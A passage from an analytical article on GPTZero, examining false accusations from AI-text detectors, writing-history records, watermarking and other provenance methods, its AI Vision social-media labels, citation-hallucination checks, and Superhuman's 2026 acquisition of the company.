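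Suppose the detector flags 900 honest students and 90 percent of them have a convincing record of their writing. Then 810 can clear themselves and 90 cannot, perhaps because they wrote by hand or in a program that kept no history. All 900 still have to answer an accusation by showing that they did nothing wrong, whereas in an ordinary misconduct case the burden of proof is on the school.

In *Falsely Accused of AI Cheating?*, a guide on GPTZero's blog, Barlow promises to help readers "fight for your innocence" and calls knowing how to prove you didn't use AI an increasingly indispensable skill. She suggests that students scan their work before submitting it and use the Writing Report routinely. This is sensible advice for a nervous student, but it means that students who have done nothing wrong take on extra work and lose some privacy because of errors in a product that the same company sells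 to their teachers.

Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student at the University of California at San Diego, told Davalos and Yin that he already checks his assignments with GPTZero and spends most of his time on them changing words to avoid a false flag, which he thinks makes his writing worse. Greenhalgh (2026), in *How a Yale AI-cheating dispute became a 13-count federal lawsuit*, a short blog post on the Rignol case, argues that the mere existence of these technologies creates "a multilayered climate of suspicion and distrust". He finds Rignol's story "fishy" but still thinks his distrust of detectors is reasonable. He is criticizing detectors, but a replay that teachers open after a flag depends on the same suspicion.

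One argument for writing records is that teachers suspected students of cheating before they had detectors and would still do so without them. Adam Lloyd, an English professor at the University of Maryland, told Davalos and Yin that he relies on his knowledge of his students' writing instead of Turnitin, and that if he is suspicious he will "have an open discussion". That approach is humane, but intuition also makes mistakes. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge whether essays were AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified only 67.8 percent as AI-generated. If GPTZero was right about those essays, nearly a third of the officers' suspicions fell on honest applicants. A school that replaced its detector with instinct might accuse more honest students than before, and those students would need their drafts just as much.

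Drafts do sometimes clear students of false accusations. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a teacher, Taylor Hahn, who cleared a student flagged by Turnitin after seeing the student's drafts. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, told Bloomberg that students ask for a way to show that their work is theirs. In an endorsement on GPTZero's page for educators, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, calls GPTZero a "magnifying glass" that leads to a better exchange of ideas. Chechitelli's company sells a competing product and Weingarten's union is a GPTZero partner, so support from Karr and colleagues carries more weight. They criticize detectors severely, yet say that teachers must pair any flag with the drafting history.

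GPTZero gives teachers similar advice. When a scan suggests AI use, the company recommends asking students to show their process, through edit history or an in-person assessment, and looking for patterns across several assignments. The second suggestion needs care because a student whose natural style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. Two false flags on the same student would be very unlikely only if the detector's errors were random. Olmsted's teacher told her that the software had flagged her writing at least once before, apparently treating this as further evidence against her.

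The company is also inconsistent about punishment. Its product page warns against using results to punish, while Barlow writes only that a result should not be the sole evidence for punishment, which lets a school use it alongside other evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1632* (2026) describes GPTZero as "one factor" in Yale's investigation of Rignol, which roughly fits Barlow's rule but is hard to reconcile with the product page.

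## Where does GPTZero stand in the wider argument over authentic writing?

GPTZero investigates a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it, by scanning the finished text and recording the writing process. Two other methods depend on people GPTZero doesn't control. AI companies can mark their models' output, and authors can declare that they wrote a text themselves.

### Four ways to show where a text came from

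An AI detector doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so it can check a stranger's post as well as a student's essay. But it only gives an estimate, and a cutoff that reduces false accusations also misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first set the highest error rate they will tolerate, then compare how detectors perform within that limit.

For older writing, a date is better evidence of human authorship than a detector scan, but a date can't show that a person wrote a new essay. GPTZero offers $1,000 to the first person who finds 750 consecutive human-written words from 2020 or earlier that its current detector rates as at least 75 percent AI. It accepts an archived web page or a book edition as proof of the date.

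A recording such as the Writing Report can show when words entered a document and whether someone typed or pasted them. It requires the writer to have used suitable software before any dispute began, and someone can still produce a misleading record by retyping a chatbot's answer.

AI companies can mark text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word, then makes the model favour the "green" half. Anyone with the key can count the green words. A person who wrote 200 words without the key would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, and would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million passages. In principle, plain writing doesn't raise the count, so the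 test shouldn't penalise people writing in a second language. The pattern survives retyping, but a thorough rewrite by another model can remove it.

Content Credentials, an open standard used mostly for images and video, relies on signed metadata instead. Software attaches a record of how someone made a file, including any use of AI, and a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. This works better for photographs than for essays, because copying an essay's text into another document usually leaves the record behind.

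The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it. The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input, so it won't settle many arguments about essays polished with AI. People can also run a freely available model on their own computers without a watermark. A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote a text.

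Declarations make authors responsible for vouching for their own work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors display a "Human Authored" mark on a book if they declare that a person wrote it, apart from minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. The Guild largely takes their word for it, so a dishonest author could get the mark, but only by making a false statement under their own name.

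Authors often don't disclose AI use when they have a reason to hide it. GPTZero describes a 2026 study in which University of Washington researchers used its detector on ophthalmology papers. By 2025, about a quarter of the sampled papers probably contained AI-generated text, and no author had disclosed it. That finding depends on the detector's accuracy, but relying on unchecked declarations would have identified none of those papers.

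### AI Vision

GPTZero took detection well beyond schools in February 2026, when it launched AI Vision, a browser extension feature that labels posts as the user scrolls. GPTZero's *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms* listed three sites (LinkedIn, X and Reddit) and four labels: Human, AI Detected, AI Polished and Mixed. By October it also covered Facebook, YouTube, Medium, Substack and two prediction markets, according to a GPTZero support page (2026). Users can turn it on for Gmail, Outlook, Amazon and Google Reviews. They have to be logged in, and the free plan allows 100 scans an hour.

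In December, *Scrolling through ghosts* (Avikam Mangla and Cui, 2026) reported on 43 million posts that users had scanned since February. From July to October, the tool labelled 18 percent of posts on the five main social platforms as AI, 3 percent as mixed and 79 percent as human. LinkedIn had the highest AI share at 42 percent, followed by Facebook at 25 percent, X at 13 percent, and Reddit and YouTube at about 5 percent each. The AI share was 38 percent among posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters.

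These figures come from the feeds of people who chose to install an AI detector, and those feeds may differ from everyone else's. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reported a similar pattern among users of Pangram's extension who had agreed to share their results. LinkedIn probably does have more AI writing than the other sites, but Pangram's sample has much the same weakness. It is also unclear what counts as "AI", because Mangla and Cui name only three labels and leave out "AI Polished". That omission matters on LinkedIn, where many people may write a draft and ask a chatbot to tidy it.

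The apparent growth over the year is less certain. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports a rise from around 10 percent in February to just over 19 percent in October. But the February figure covers three platforms, while the October figure covers five, including Facebook, which has a high rate. The share has held steady at 18 to 19 percent since July, when the five-platform figures begin.

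That plateau is hard to reconcile with the companies' forecasts. When Superhuman announced the purchase of GPTZero in June, it cited a prediction from GPTZero's live tracker that the internet would be entirely AI-generated within five years. GPTZero bases the tracker's countdown on growth rates at X, LinkedIn and Reddit. Extending a few months of growth in a straight line would be a weak method even if the growth had continued.

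AI Vision also extends the problem of false accusations to online posts. GPTZero puts its current detector's false positive rate below 1 in 50,000 for essay-length texts. If people wrote 34 million of the scanned posts and the detector were as accurate on those, it would label up to 680 of them as AI. The true number could be much higher, since many posts are far shorter than essays. People whose posts are mislabeled in a stranger's browser will probably never find out, so they won't be able to offer a draft as evidence, as an accused student can.

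In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins says a week with Pangram's extension felt like having "X-ray vision". He writes that people had begun "Pangramming" Substack authors, exposing them for supposed AI use, and warns that such an extension needs full access to the user's feed. He is criticising Pangram, but GPTZero invites the same behaviour. Its tracker lists "Top AI Authors", which is hard to reconcile with Tian's statement that he doesn't want to police the internet. At the launch, Tian said AI Vision would show "who writes with AI and who still thinks for themselves". A badge can't show who thinks for themselves, because a person can think hard about a post and then have a model word it.

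### Is half the internet AI-generated?

Both companies justified Superhuman's purchase of GPTZero by citing research on the spread of AI-generated content. Superhuman wrote that half of the internet is now AI-generated, "according to a recent study from Graphite", a marketing agency, but did not mention there that GPTZero had helped with the research. GPTZero disclosed its role, referring to "research we conducted with Graphite".

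The study's claim is narrower than the slogan. Superhuman says in its press release that articles published online are split equally between primarily AI-generated and human-written, but the internet also includes comments, shop listings, forum threads and decades of older pages. This helps explain why GPTZero's tracker, which counts texts scanned in feeds and on publishing sites, showed 16 percent the day after the announcement, according to BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (2026).

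A study on this scale has to use a detector to sort the articles, since nobody can ask thousands of anonymous writers how they worked. If a detector has recall r and a false positive rate f, and the true share of AI articles is s, it will flag a share of rs + f(1 − s). With 99 percent recall and 1 percent false positives, it would flag 50 percent of articles if the true share were 50 percent, because the two kinds of error cancel, and 13.7 percent if the true share were 13 percent. Modest error rates would thus change the headline figure only slightly. The choice of articles and the rule for calling a partly AI-written one "primarily" AI could matter more.

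The same study found that people wrote 86 percent of the articles that appear in Google Search. If both figures describe comparable pools of articles, a human-written article is about six times as likely to appear there as an AI-written one (86 divided by 14). Superhuman presents this as a sign that human work is gaining value. It is also reassuring, since much of the AI-written half apparently gets few readers through Google.

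### Checking whether sources exist

GPTZero's most convincing findings of 2026 came from its hallucination detector, which looks for invented references, statistics and claims and doesn't need to establish who wrote the text. Language models sometimes cite articles that don't exist, giving them plausible titles and the names of real researchers and journals. The software flags a reference when it can't find a matching source, and a reader can then search for the article in the journal.

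In January, GPTZero applied the check to papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lichtenberg reports that it found more than 100 hallucinated citations, while GPTZero now refers to more than 100 papers with hallucinations. These counts are different because one paper can contain several false citations. The company has since run an automated search for invented citations in published reports, and its findings on the professional services firms EY and KPMG reached the front page of the Financial Times.

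Anyone can look up the cited article to confirm such a finding without trusting GPTZero, and the result does not depend on who wrote the paper. A reader who doubts an AI score has nothing comparable to look up. The check can be wrong if a real but obscure source is not in the database or a typing mistake makes a genuine reference hard to find, but the author can usually clear up such errors easily by producing the source.

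The check is a poor test of authorship, though, because a person can invent references and a chatbot with access to a library can avoid inventing any. A real source may also not support the sentence that cites it, which is why Superhuman lists a separate service for checking that sources support the claims.

### The sale to Superhuman

Superhuman announced on June 23, 2026 that it had agreed to buy GPTZero for an undisclosed price. The Next Web reported that GPTZero then had 19 million registered users, $30 million in annual recurring revenue and 30 employees, and had raised only $13.5 million. The data company PitchBook valued GPTZero at more than $88 million. A source told Lichtenberg that the deal returned at least ten times the money raised, which would mean $135 million or more.

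The sale appears to have closed, but the date is unclear. In October, Lichtenberg described Superhuman as GPTZero's "new parent company" and reported that Tian and Cui were leading a combined authenticity team there. Cui remains GPTZero's chief technology officer and is also a director of engineering at Superhuman. In December, AlleyWatch's *Superhuman Acquires Hoop, the AI Task Manager Built by Trello’s Early Executives* (2026) listed GPTZero among the companies Superhuman had "recently acquired".

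Superhuman's purchase of GPTZero gave it access to a much larger audience. Superhuman says it has 40 million daily users, and it plans to put GPTZero into Go, an assistant that works across other apps and websites. GPTZero says users had often asked for detection in their email, which Superhuman's mail products could provide.

The obvious objection to Superhuman's acquisition of GPTZero is that Superhuman sells AI writing help. *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero* (Washenko, 2026) called the purchase "odd-seeming" in its subheading, and Begeek's *GPTZero rejoint Superhuman pour renforcer la détection de contenus IA* (2026) said it raised questions of credibility and trust. GPTZero had made a similar criticism in September 2024, when it named Grammarly, as Superhuman was then called, among the companies that "profit off AI usage". Twenty-one months later, GPTZero agreed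 to join that company, and its announcement did not mention the earlier remark.

The conflict is greatest over AI-edited text. Superhuman now profits both from Grammarly's "improve" function, which sharply changed detector scores in Bloomberg's test, and from a detector that flags the edited text. People who pay for rewriting would prefer a lenient detector, while schools would prefer a strict one. A student could also pay Superhuman both to edit an essay and to check whether the editing is detectable. This doesn't mean Superhuman will bias the results, and outsiders could test for bias by running the same Grammarly-edited essays through each new version of GPTZero.

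The companies answer that writers and readers want the same thing. Superhuman says its tools address "both sides of the equation", helping readers learn where a text came from and writers use AI responsibly. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the deal would bring "the most trusted writing tool and the most trusted AI detector into one platform". GPTZero promises its mission will stay the same. These are statements of intent, and neither company has explained who would decide what to do if a more accurate detector hurt sales of writing tools.

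A better defence is that Superhuman knows what its own AI wrote, while GPTZero has to guess whether a chatbot wrote a sentence. Grammarly's Authorship tool already records how a document came about. If that record reliably identified every sentence Superhuman's AI supplied, a teacher would have direct evidence about those sentences instead of an estimate, but would still need a detector for text pasted from ChatGPT.

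Superhuman also argues that two detectors are better than one, since each learned from different data. That depends on how people combine their results. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human essays and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only one human essay in 10,000. But if a teacher acts when either one flags an essay, the false positive rate rises to almost 2 percent. The mistakes are probably related, since both detectors can wrongly flag the same plain style, and they would become more closely related if the combined team trained both detectors on the same data.

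Superhuman is also in a separate dispute over authenticity. According to BetaKit, it faces a class-action lawsuit, filed earlier in 2026, over a feature that generated editing suggestions based on well-known authors and academics without their consent.

### What should "authentic" mean?

Superhuman says readers should ask "whether the thinking, the argument, and the original voice belong to a person". That standard is reasonable, but neither company's tools measure it directly. A student could get an argument from ChatGPT and write it in her own words, and both the scan and the replay might look human. A researcher could spend a year on an idea and have a model write the paper, and the detector would flag it.

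Hernandez (2026) gives an example from before chatbots in *80% AI Generated*, an essay on "who gets to have a co-writer". His doctoral adviser, Elizabeth Bates, once wrote 25 pages in 75 minutes, yet she still had an assistant, Meiti Opie, who corrected the grammar and formatting of her manuscripts. For Hernandez, academic writing felt like "translation under duress". A detector would not have flagged Bates's manuscripts, though a second person had worked on them, but it might flag the work of a scholar who gets similar help from a model because he can't afford an assistant. The comparison is limited because correcting an argument is different from supplying one, but it does show that "a human wrote this" has never meant that the named author chose every word.

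Some institutions have started to judge whether authors take responsibility for their work instead. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, introduced a one-year ban for unchecked AI-generated content, and GPTZero claims some credit for the change. Authors can still use a model under this rule if they verify its output, but posting invented references violates it.

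That seems the right standard for a consultancy report. The client is paying for correct advice and for a firm that will take responsibility for it. A report typed entirely by hand with false figures would be worse than a sound one drafted by a model, because the effort put into writing a report doesn't make its conclusions true.

A student's essay is different because the teacher assigns it so that the student will practise reading, arguing and revising. If a model does that work, the student loses the practice, even if every sentence in the essay is correct. Human authorship also matters in its own right in a diary or a letter of condolence, where the reader wants to hear from a particular person. Superhuman compares human writing to organic food and handmade goods, which people value partly for how they are made. The comparison fits novels reasonably well, but few people would pay more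 for an audit just because a human wrote it.
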